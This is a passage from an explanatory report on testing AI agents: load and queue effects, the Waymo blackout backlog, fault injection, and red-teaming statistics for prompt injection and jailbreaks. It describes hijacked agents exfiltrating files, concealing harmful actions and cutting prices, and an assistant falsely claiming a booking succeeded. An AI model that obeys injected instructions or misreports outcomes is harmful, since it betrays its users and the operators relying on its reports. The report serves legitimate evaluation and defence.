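A team can measure how load changes its own service by sending the same test items at several levels of load and comparing the results item by item. It can set these levels as percentages of capacity, the highest rate of requests at which the service still meets its time limits. If the airline's service has a capacity of 50 requests a second, the team might test it at 10%, 50%, 90% and 120% of capacity, or 5, 25, 45 and 60 requests a second.

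At the highest rate, 2,000 test items would last only 33 seconds, so the team mixes them into background traffic, such as replayed messages from the day of the storm. The items should include requests that the assistant ought to refuse. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the batch settings and kernels that customers get, and including ordinary questions so that testers don't mistake general instability for a safety problem.

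The timing of the requests also matters. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) describes a load test run five times at each of eight levels, from 5 to 1,000 simulated users. Each simulated user waits for a reply before sending the next request, so the users send fewer requests when the service slows down. Stranded passengers keep sending requests even when the service is slow. To hold the load at 120%, the team has to send requests on a fixed schedule, whether or not earlier ones have been answered.

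A test also has to sustain the overload long enough for failures to appear. If 60 requests arrive each second and the service can answer only 50, the queue grows by ten a second. After two minutes, 1,200 requests are waiting and a new one is answered in about 24 seconds, which many customers would accept. After ten minutes, 6,000 are waiting and the delay is two minutes. If the website gives up on a request after one minute, the first timeouts come about five minutes into the test, so a two-minute test would miss them.

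For each item, the team records the waiting time, the server and model that handled it, whether the reply reached the length limit, and whether the filter finished. The team counts a missing reply as a failure. If it graded only the replies that arrived, the pass rate might even rise under overload, because the long and difficult requests could be the first to time out.

The table shows invented results for 2,000 items. The middle columns compare each run with a first run at 10% of capacity, in which 1,800 items passed.

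| Load | Passed at first, failed now | Failed at first, passed now | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, repeated in a different order | 17 | 18 | 90.1% |
| 50% | 18 | 16 | 89.9% |
| 90% | 45 | 41 | 89.8% |
| 120% | 240 | 12 | 78.6% |

At 90% of capacity the pass rate is almost unchanged, but the results for 86 items changed, compared with 35 when the team repeated the test, so something in the service is probably different at this load. The team can look up which servers handled those 86 items and may find that the router had started using machines with different software. At 120% the pass rate falls sharply. If 190 of the 240 new failures were missing replies, any monitoring system would have detected them. In the other 50 cases, passengers would have received a wrong answer that looked like a normal one.

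To check whether a fall in the pass rate could be chance, the team can use McNemar's test, which ignores the items that didn't change:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of items that newly failed and c the number that newly passed. If load makes no difference to the pass rate, z lies between about −2 and 2 in 95% of tests. At 90% of capacity z is 0.4, and at 120% it is 14.4. Using the same items each time also makes the comparison more precise. With two unrelated samples of 2,000 items and a pass rate of 90%, the standard error of the difference between the rates would be about 0.95 percentage points. It is about 0.3 when the items are the same and only 35 of them change result.

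The number of changed items needs its own baseline, and one repeat isn't enough to set it. When Rane restarted an unchanged set-up and ran it again, pairs of runs differed on 25 to 62 of the 3,380 items. A check based on a single pair wrongly rejected an unchanged set-up. Rane recommends either at least three baseline runs, with some in a different order, or batch-invariant kernels, which bring the baseline to zero.

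The main obstacle is cost, since the test needs a service of realistic size that no customers are using. A smaller copy is cheaper and will show what happens when the queue grows or the filter times out, but it could easily miss a fault like Anthropic's routing error, which arose because the company had several kinds of server. Continuously sending test items through the live service would catch such faults and cover whatever loads occur naturally, but the airline may have to wait a long time for a storm to bring heavy load.

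In all these runs, the booking database should respond at its normal speed and the human staff should have no queue. Any change in the results then comes from the model service, and the team can overload the tools and the staff in separate tests.

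## How heavy load reaches tools and human helpers

An agent with a fast model service can still fail its users if its tools or human helpers can't keep up. All the airline assistant's conversations share a booking database and the staff who have to approve anything outside the fare rules. Customers usually bring unrelated problems at different times, but a storm gives thousands of passengers the same problem at once, and all their conversations need more lookups and approvals.

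### How a queue grows

Suppose the airline has ten operators on duty to approve unusual rebookings. Each request takes one operator about a minute, so together they can clear about ten a minute. When eight requests arrive per minute, some still have to wait because they arrive irregularly, but the average wait is only about 12 seconds by the Erlang C formula, a standard tool for staffing call centres. At nine and a half per minute, the operators can still just keep up, but the average wait rises to about 100 seconds.

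During the storm, 15 requests arrive each minute and the queue grows by five a minute. After one hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about 30 minutes. While the surge lasts,

wait for a new request = (arrival rate − clearing rate) × time since the surge began / clearing rate

When the rate falls back to eight a minute, the queue shrinks by only two a minute, so the operators need another two and a half hours to clear it. One hour of excess demand therefore causes three and a half hours of delays.

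Each approval takes an operator as long as it did before the storm, so testers who ran conversations one after another would never see the 30-minute wait. To find it, they would have to run many conversations at once with a realistic number of operators, or do the calculation above.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote human assistant to confirm that it can go, and it stays where it is until the answer comes.

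According to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. But the blackout also caused a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions for answers and added to the congestion.

Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, give more detail. One is a response from Waymo (2026), and the other is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The table combines their timelines.

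| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals fail. Waymo reports no notable trouble at dark signals for the first few hours |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo calls some cars back because its own facilities have lost power. Emergency dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level |
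| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of problems with driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and someone had to fetch it after the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion and other causes, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 would not give a failure rate for dark signals.

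The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA thinks this is an undercount because staff were busy with the emergency. It also acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

A second queue formed on Waymo's hotline for the emergency services. Emergency dispatchers, who had about 40% more calls than usual that day, called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers called the hotline five times in one afternoon and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

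### Disagreement over the cause

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo's account supports his view of the software, since it describes cars that could cross dark signals but were waiting for people to answer.

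The queue example shows why suspending service early matters. Five minutes into the airline's surge, 25 requests are waiting. After 55 minutes there are 275, and Waymo took about that long to suspend its service once requests surged. Suspending a taxi service also doesn't clear the streets at once, which fits the large number of reports after 6 pm.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow beyond what a shortage of assistants alone would cause. He noticed that some stopped cars were blocking others. If car A blocks car B and an assistant answers B first, B still can't move. An assistant who sees each car separately can't tell that A is in the way.

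A car waiting for an answer can't send another request, so a fleet's queue, unlike the airline's, can't hold more requests than the fleet has cars. If the queue reached that limit, every car would be standing still.

Outsiders can't calculate how many remote assistants Waymo needed during the blackout, because the actual request rate and handling time are not public. Waymo (2026) said in a post about remote assistance that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. At one minute per request, the 829 cars in the blackout area could have overwhelmed all 70 assistants if each car asked for help more than about once every 12 minutes. Senator Markey questioned seven companies about their remote helpers, and none disclosed how often the helpers intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote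 helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and found that they worked well in smaller outages. After the blackout, it added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more information and send fewer requests for help.

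Marking a region reduces the number of requests arriving per minute instead of adding human assistants, and it can be very effective. If the airline's assistant asked for approval half as often during the storm, its ten operators would receive 7.5 requests a minute and have almost no queue. But the car now makes a decision alone for each request that Waymo removes, so Waymo has to test that its cars decide correctly in the cases where they used to ask.

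At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and described a new system for deciding which problems to handle first. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that the company declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars or to say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

State regulators have written rules since the blackout, but these are not findings about its cause. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced in April that companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, and report immobilised cars. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The California Public Utilities Commission has yet to rule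 on the blackout. Its proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), dated 4 September, covers exemptions, permits, airports and similar matters, but has no section on the stoppages.

Three days after the emergency provisions took effect, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in a parking area at San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, KQED reports. More than 100,000 people were at the waterfront. Tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. The overloaded helpers in this case were tow-truck crews. The alert for dead traffic signals would not have helped, because the trouble was caused by a crowd.

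### Single-car trials and fleet-wide drills

A trial with one car could not have revealed the backlog, because the car would have reached a dark traffic signal, requested confirmation, received a prompt answer and crossed. Seven thousand such trials would have ended the same way. The outages Waymo had already handled were more realistic, but too small to overload its human assistants.

California's new rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before a company can apply to deploy passenger cars. A handful of cars can cover that distance without competing for human help. The rules also require a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicles and the company's operations are safe. A company could include evidence about surges in requests for help, but the DMV's announcement does not mention a fleet-wide drill.

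The easiest test that could have revealed the problem is a calculation. Waymo knew how many cars and assistants it had, and the smaller outages should have shown it roughly how often a car asks for help at a dark signal. It could have used these figures to estimate the number of requests in a blackout covering a third of the city. The weakness of this method is that it assumes cars ask for help as often in a large blackout as in a small one, even though congestion in a large blackout makes every junction harder to interpret.

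The company could test that estimate by running a drill with real people. It could send simulated confirmation requests to a normal shift of assistants at the rate it expects in a large blackout, while other staff play dispatchers calling the hotline. It could measure each request's wait without putting any cars on the street. Like an overload test of the model service, the drill has to last long enough for a queue to build up, so it should run for at least an hour.

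This kind of drill doesn't test what happens when cars block one another, which would require a good traffic simulation or an exercise on real roads. It also assumes that the assistants can reach the cars. Smith suggests that a power cut could take down wireless communication, in which case extra assistants wouldn't help. The company would need a separate run in which the cars get no answers, to see whether they get out of the way by themselves.

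SFMTA asked the state to require tabletop exercises, in which the company and public agencies talk through an invented emergency. It also asked the state to require exercises on the road when an agency requests them. A tabletop exercise might reveal that nobody has decided when to suspend the service, but it is less likely to show how fast a queue grows unless someone brings the figures.

SFMTA also wants the requirements to increase with the size of the fleet, and the queue example supports this. Ten operators who can handle eight requests a minute would fall behind if the fleet grew by half and sent 12, even if each car drove as well as before. A company that passed a drill with 500 cars would therefore have to repeat it before running 750. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman went further, arguing that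 a company that handles a blackout badly should have to prove that it can handle an earthquake.

### Fault injection

Testers can imitate overloaded tools more easily than overloaded people. They can deliberately cause errors such as timeouts or refused tool calls during a test. This practice, called fault injection, is well established in ordinary software. Netflix, for example, causes failures in its running systems to check that they recover.

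Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, applied it to language-model agents. A small program sits between the agent and its tools. Each time the agent calls a tool, the program draws a random number and either lets the call through, returns an error message or alters the result. The main kinds of fault are:

- timeouts, which may go away if the agent tries again
- rate limits, where a tool refuses calls because it has received too many
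- partial responses, with some of the data missing
- changes in the format of the data
- stale data, which was correct earlier

In one task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a customer called Bob. The database holds one flight at 500 and another at 300, and the agent passes if Bob has a confirmed seat on the cheaper one. If a partial response left out the cheaper flight, the agent could book the other one with no sign of a mistake, whereas an error message would at least show that something went wrong.

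ReliabilityBench varies the number of repeated runs, the wording of the task, and the rate of tool faults. As in pass^k, all the repeated runs must succeed. The wording ranges from the original text to versions with synonyms and reordered conditions, and then to versions that also add irrelevant details or a correction halfway through. In the experiments, the fault rate was either zero or about 17.5% of tool calls.

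Gupta wrote 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and ran them with two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Each model was tested in two agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion. ReAct alternates between reasoning and calling tools, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its failures and revises its approach. Gupta ran every combination twice, for 480 runs per model, and used another 320 runs to compare kinds of fault, for a total of 1,280.

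Rewording the tasks lowered Gemini's pass rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Half the runs at each level of rewording also had faults added. GPT-4o ended with almost the same pass rate, 88.75%, but cost 82 times as much. Adding faults lowered the results by 7.5 percentage points for ReAct and 10 for Reflexion.

The comparison between kinds of fault used the original wording.

| Faults during the test | Runs passed, out of 80 | Pass rate |
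|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 | 98.75% |
| Partial responses only | 78 | 97.5% |
| A mixture | 77 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 75 | 93.75% |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but they led to only two more failed runs than the mixture did and four more than timeouts, which could easily be chance. Gupta also observed that agents tended to abandon a task when they hit a rate limit instead of retrying. That would be a serious weakness under heavy load, when tools are most likely to refuse calls.

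ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). This comparison also calls for caution, because a gap of this size would appear about one time in eight even if the two designs were equally good. Reflexion made an average of 1.8 extra tool calls after each fault, compared with 1.2 for ReAct.

The fall under rewording is better supported, but it amounts to 14 more failed runs out of 160 and may come from very few tasks. Each task ran eight times at each level of wording, so two tasks that failed every run after rewording could account for all of it. Gupta advises developers to expect 70–80% in real use when a benchmark reports 90%. Twenty invented tasks are too few to support a general rule like that, and both models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

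The whole experiment cost under $10, including 12 cents for Gemini's 480 runs, so cost did not prevent a larger study. Most of the work in a study with hundreds of tasks would be writing the tasks and checking that the reworded versions still have the same correct answer.

### Faults that many agents share

ReliabilityBench draws each fault independently, as if every agent had the tools to itself. This makes retrying look very effective. If 17.5% of calls fail at random, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.175³, or about 0.5%.

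Under heavy load, calls fail because other agents are using the same tool. Suppose the airline's booking database can answer 100 calls a second and refuses any above that. The assistant's many conversations produce 110 new calls a second, and each refused call gets up to two more attempts. If f is the share of calls the database refuses, then

total calls per second = 110 × (1 + f + f²)

and f is itself the share of that total above 100. The two agree at about 182 calls a second, with 45% refused. The chance that all three attempts fail is now 0.45³, or about 9%.

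Without retries, the database would have refused 10 of every 110 calls, which is also 9%. Retrying helps no more passengers overall, but it raises the load by about 65%. If refusing a call also takes the database some work, retries leave it less capacity to answer calls. Longer pauses between attempts can help in a short surge because they move some calls to a quieter moment. A test that injects faults at random would give both kinds of retry good scores and couldn't show which one makes an overload worse.

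Testers can correct this by having the fault injector keep a single count of calls from all the agents in the test and refuse those above the limit, instead of drawing a random number for each call. They can then run 10, then 100, then 1,000 conversations at once and compare the pass rates. They can add human operators by simulating an approver who takes longer to answer as the queue grows. Running many agents together is also worthwhile because incidents in 2026 showed large groups of agents behaving in ways that single-agent tests had not revealed.

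OpenAI's researchers say that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment, so the grader also has to check what the agent does after a fault. When the booking tool refuses a call during the storm, the assistant might tell the passenger that the change failed and offer to try later, or it might claim that she has a seat. The database is the same in both cases, so a program that checks only the database would give both replies the same mark.

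## What red teaming covers and misses

Heavy load affects customers regardless of what they type, but attackers choose the messages most likely to make the assistant fail. They also reuse whatever works, so their share of use and the failure rate they cause both change over time. If one wording in 1,000 gets a false refund from the airline's assistant, customers choosing wordings at random would get the refund 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who has found that wording would get it almost every time.

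Red teamers usually report how hard it was to make a system fail. Much of their work now concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. They also test for jailbreaks, which get a model to give help its developer has forbidden.

### Success by number of attempts

An attacker usually gets more than one try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

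probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so a 99% pass rate under attack is weak protection against someone with time to keep trying. If the airline locks an account after five suspicious refund requests, the chance falls to 4.9% per account. To get the same protection by improving the model while still allowing 100 attempts, the airline would need to cut the success rate of each attempt from 1% to 0.05%.

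An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a developer's report on its tests of a new model), Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the instruction hidden in the email works on one agent in 1,000, the attacker again has a 63% chance of at least one success, and each user sees only one attempt.

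When a test covers many different tasks, the share of tasks broken usually rises more slowly than the formula predicts. Suppose a red team has 100 goals for the airline's assistant, such as getting a false refund or another passenger's address. Ninety of them are impossible, and each attempt at the other ten succeeds 10% of the time, so the average success rate is 1%, as before. After 100 attempts at each goal, the team has almost certainly achieved all ten possible goals, which is 10% of the total rather than the 63% the formula predicts.

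Published results show this pattern. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, gives figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table also includes figures for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and for two newer models from Anthropic's September card.

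| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompt injection | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 17.5% |

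The gaps suggest that some tasks were much easier to break than others, and CAISI's results for single tasks confirm this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's five tasks also varied widely in severity. One was to make the agent send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to make it send out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. An average of 57% over these tasks is hard to interpret, and CAISI recommends looking at each one separately.

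The formula can also give too low an estimate. It assumes that p stays the same, but an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance of succeeding on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack set is a benchmark of prepared attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker adjusts each new attempt based on the model's earlier responses.

CAISI's 2025 evaluation is an early example of how much new attacks can change a test's results. Its staff used AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated workplaces, and chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was then among the best models at resisting hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The staff and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.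 The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and messaging settings, although they weren't designed for them.

Anthropic's September card also reports results for both fixed and adaptive attacks on newer models. For the fixed test, Gray Swan, a security company that runs red-teaming competitions, selected 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases overall and 0.3% in coding. For the adaptive test, Gray Swan's attack program Shade had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded on 9.26% of tries, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios.

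These figures partly measure Opus 4.8, the older model that answers when a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the answers in the adaptive test. The clearest comparison is therefore between its results as the substitute under fixed attacks and under Shade. The fixed attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 runs (0.06%), while Shade succeeded in 9.77% of its attempts. The scenarios differed, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

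Shade had advantages that real attackers usually lack. It had trained on the same 40 scenarios, and nobody blocked it after the first few dozen failures. But it had trained against earlier Claude models, not the ones in the test, so an attacker who studied the current models might do better. Anthropic plans to use a stronger version of Shade as its main coding test. It describes the new attacker as a stress test rather than a picture of the threats it expects.

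### How a clean result becomes outdated

A fixed attack set becomes less useful as attackers find new methods and developers train their models to resist the old ones. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a ranking of models on 1,000 handwritten adversarial prompts, has been labeled "deprecated" since January 2025. Passing all 1,000 today would mostly show that a model's developer had made it resistant to old attacks.

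Red-teaming results can change within weeks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a July figure of 2.0% for how often attackers succeeded against Opus 5 when given 15 tries from Gray Swan's set. Anthropic's September card puts the figure at 4.8%. In the meantime, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also changed the set-up so that another model could answer blocked requests, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

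A fixed set of attacks also favours models that were not in the competition it came from, because contestants tailor their attacks to the models in the competition. Anthropic now reports results only for models that were not in the competitions. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the resulting rates come from attacks designed for other systems, much like the 11% that CAISI measured before its staff wrote new attacks.

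OpenAI trains an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find prompt injections, and then trains its products on those attacks. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. Because OpenAI had trained the model against GPT-Red, that figure may not carry over to an attacker that uses different methods. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a failure rate of 3.77%, about 75 times as high, for instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

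The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.3% on the attack success rate (three divided by 129), but this limit applies only if future attacks come from the same source as those in the test, and attackers will drop the methods that failed and look for others.

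A change in attack success rate between two models can be hard to interpret. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, while Shade succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in coding against the later Opus 4.8. Either the model got weaker or the attacks got stronger, and a team could find out which only by running the newer attacks on both models.

### Public competitions

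Competitions attract far more attackers than a developer can employ. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, describes one that ran for a month in spring 2025. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times across 44 scenarios, competing for $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 of the attacks succeeded.

About 3.4% of attempts in this contest succeeded. The paper's average success rate, which counts user sessions instead of attempts, is 12.7%. Contestants also made every model misbehave in every way the organisers had asked for, which is a success rate of 100%. All three figures are correct, so a success rate means little unless readers know what it is a share of.

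The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single attack succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten were enough in nearly all scenarios for most models. The best models have improved since then. In a newer Gray Swan comparison, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. But they compromised an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time, so the improvement does not extend to every model that an airline might use.

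*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest with $40,000 in prizes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

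Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts over 37 scenarios, or about 324 in each. If all scenarios had been equally hard and attracted equal effort, then by the formula, contestants would have broken about 30 of them, but they broke 13. The 0.5% is an average over those 13 scenarios and the 24 that nobody broke, so it doesn't describe either group.

Dziemian and colleagues rightly warn against reading their rates as measures of security in real use. They also call the rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn, because contestants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. "Upper bound" seems too strong, because the rates average over beginners and experts, and a small number of contestants produced much of the data. OpenAI later ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on a copy of this contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, Help Net Security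 reports, while people had succeeded in only a small share.

### What the result depends on

The GPT-Red comparison shows that results depend strongly on who does the testing, and *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives more detail. FAR.AI, a security research nonprofit, combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that experts helped design. It counted a jailbreak as "universal" if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert-assisted ones were universal. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 and 231 were. A red team without experts would have found problems in both models but greatly underestimated them.

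Red-teaming results also depend on how much time attackers have, including the length of each conversation. The technology company Cisco tested 15 models with about 30,000 single messages and nearly 7,000 attacks that continued over several turns. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73% when the attacker could continue after a refusal. The rate against Claude models rose from a few per cent to between 11% and 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single messages but had the lowest rate of all in longer conversations, about 8%. Because the two tests rank the models differently, a buyer can't work out one result from the other.

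A single setting can have as large an effect. In Cisco's test, attacks over several turns succeeded 88% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and about half as often with it on. Testers can also get such settings wrong. According to Anthropic's September card, Gray Swan had labelled some earlier tests of Claude 5 models "without thinking" when the models were thinking, because a default had changed.

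Tests may be run with safeguards outside the model on or off. With a safeguard that checks tool results for hidden instructions, Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 in coding fell from 9.26% of attempts to 2.05%. The number of scenarios in which it succeeded at least once fell less, from 31 to 18, because 200 attempts are often enough to get past a good filter once. The remaining risk therefore depends on whether the airline would notice the first 50 failed attempts.

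The test may also leave out parts of the system. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise in a simulation and then attack a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, which an AI agent runs. GPT-Red got the agent to cut one item's price to $0.50, list an expensive item at the same price and cancel another customer's order. A test of the language model alone could have shown that it follows bad instructions, but not whether the shop software would accept the new price. A simple rule against selling below cost might have stopped two of the three attacks.

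Red teamers may also have more or less access than real attackers. Dziemian's contestants could see more than an outsider would, but someone who has worked on the airline's booking system might know more than they did. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) notes that most AI experts overlook the risk from insiders. Red teamers are also limited by the languages they know, and the same paper notes that most such testing is still in English.

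Finally, an attack's measured success rate depends on what counts as a success. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attackers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its success rate was 8.5% because only about half of those attempts also met the rules on concealment in the reply. The rate for Opus 4.5 was 0.5%, and would have been about 2% if the harmful action alone had counted. Concealment is worth studying, but a false refund costs an airline money whether or not the assistant mentions it.

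The definition also explains some results for Claude Fable 5 that seem to conflict. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which reports on hundreds of thousands of automated attacks based on 7,826 harmful requests, concludes that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resist most attacks but have more remaining weaknesses than overall figures suggest. These findings are compatible because an attack that works on a few requests is not universal. Soon after the launch, a hacker publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

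### Measuring what a red team has covered

A red team can start with a list of attack surfaces, the places where an attacker's text can enter the system. For the airline, these might be the chat window, forwarded emails, uploaded files, notes in the booking record and the websites of partner hotels. Combining these five surfaces with four goals, six languages and two conversation lengths (short and long) gives 240 combinations. If the team has tried only 60 of them, it can at least see which 180 remain.

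Such a list contains only what people have thought of, and it can go out of date when the product changes. Dziemian and colleagues compared eight earlier tests of agent security and found that none included coding agents, although companies were already using these agents. A tick doesn't show how much effort went into testing, so it helps to record the number of attempts and the hours spent on each combination.

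Diversity scores measure how different the attacks are from one another. A program can group attacks by similarity and calculate the effective number of groups:

effective number of groups = 1 / (the sum, over all groups, of (share of attacks in the group)²)

If 100 attacks fall evenly into ten groups, the effective number of groups is ten. If 91 of the attacks are variations on one idea and the other nine groups have one attack each, the effective number is about 1.2. A number that low means the red team has mostly repeated itself.

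A diversity score depends on how finely the program sorts the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues had language models describe the strategies in their contest, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. A clustering program sorted these into nearly 1,000 groups, which the researchers then reduced to 27. One could report either number as the contest's diversity. A high score also shows only that the attacks differ from one another, not that they include the ones a real attacker would use.

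The overlap between independent testers gives a rough estimate of how many failures they have all missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake: they catch some, mark them, release them and see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose the airline hires two red teams that don't communicate. Team A finds 30 different weaknesses and team B finds 20, of which 12 are also on A's list. B has found 12 of A's 30, or 40%. If B found 40% of all weaknesses, its 20 imply a total of 50:

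estimated total = (number A found × number B found) / number both found = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

Together the teams found 38 different weaknesses out of an estimated total of about 50, which leaves about 12 still to be found. With numbers this small, the estimated total could easily be off by a dozen.

A bigger problem is that some weaknesses are easier to find than others. Both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. In an extreme case, 60 more weaknesses might appear only in Yoruba, which neither team speaks. The lists and the overlap would be the same, so the estimate would still be 50. It is therefore best to treat the estimate as a minimum and to choose teams with different skills and languages.

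The teams must also agree on what counts as the same weakness. If they count every wording as a separate weakness, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate of how many remain unfound will be very large. If they sort everything into five broad types, both teams will probably have found all five, and the estimate will be zero.

A single team can also use its own records to estimate the chance that its next successful attack will reveal a new weakness. This chance is roughly the number of weaknesses the team has found exactly once, divided by its total number of successful attacks. If the team has 400 successful attacks and has found eight weaknesses exactly once, the chance is about 2%. The estimate holds only while the same people keep working in the same way.

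The 2026 contest probably left some widely effective attacks undiscovered. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and a single contestant out of 464 submitted all of them. Others may have had the same idea in different words, but if only one person found this attack, contestants could easily have missed others like it. Successes against each model also rose almost in a straight line with the number of attempts and did not level off. This is weaker evidence, because contestants could reuse a successful attack with a few words changed, and the organisers removed only exact duplicates.

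### The dispute over what red teaming is for

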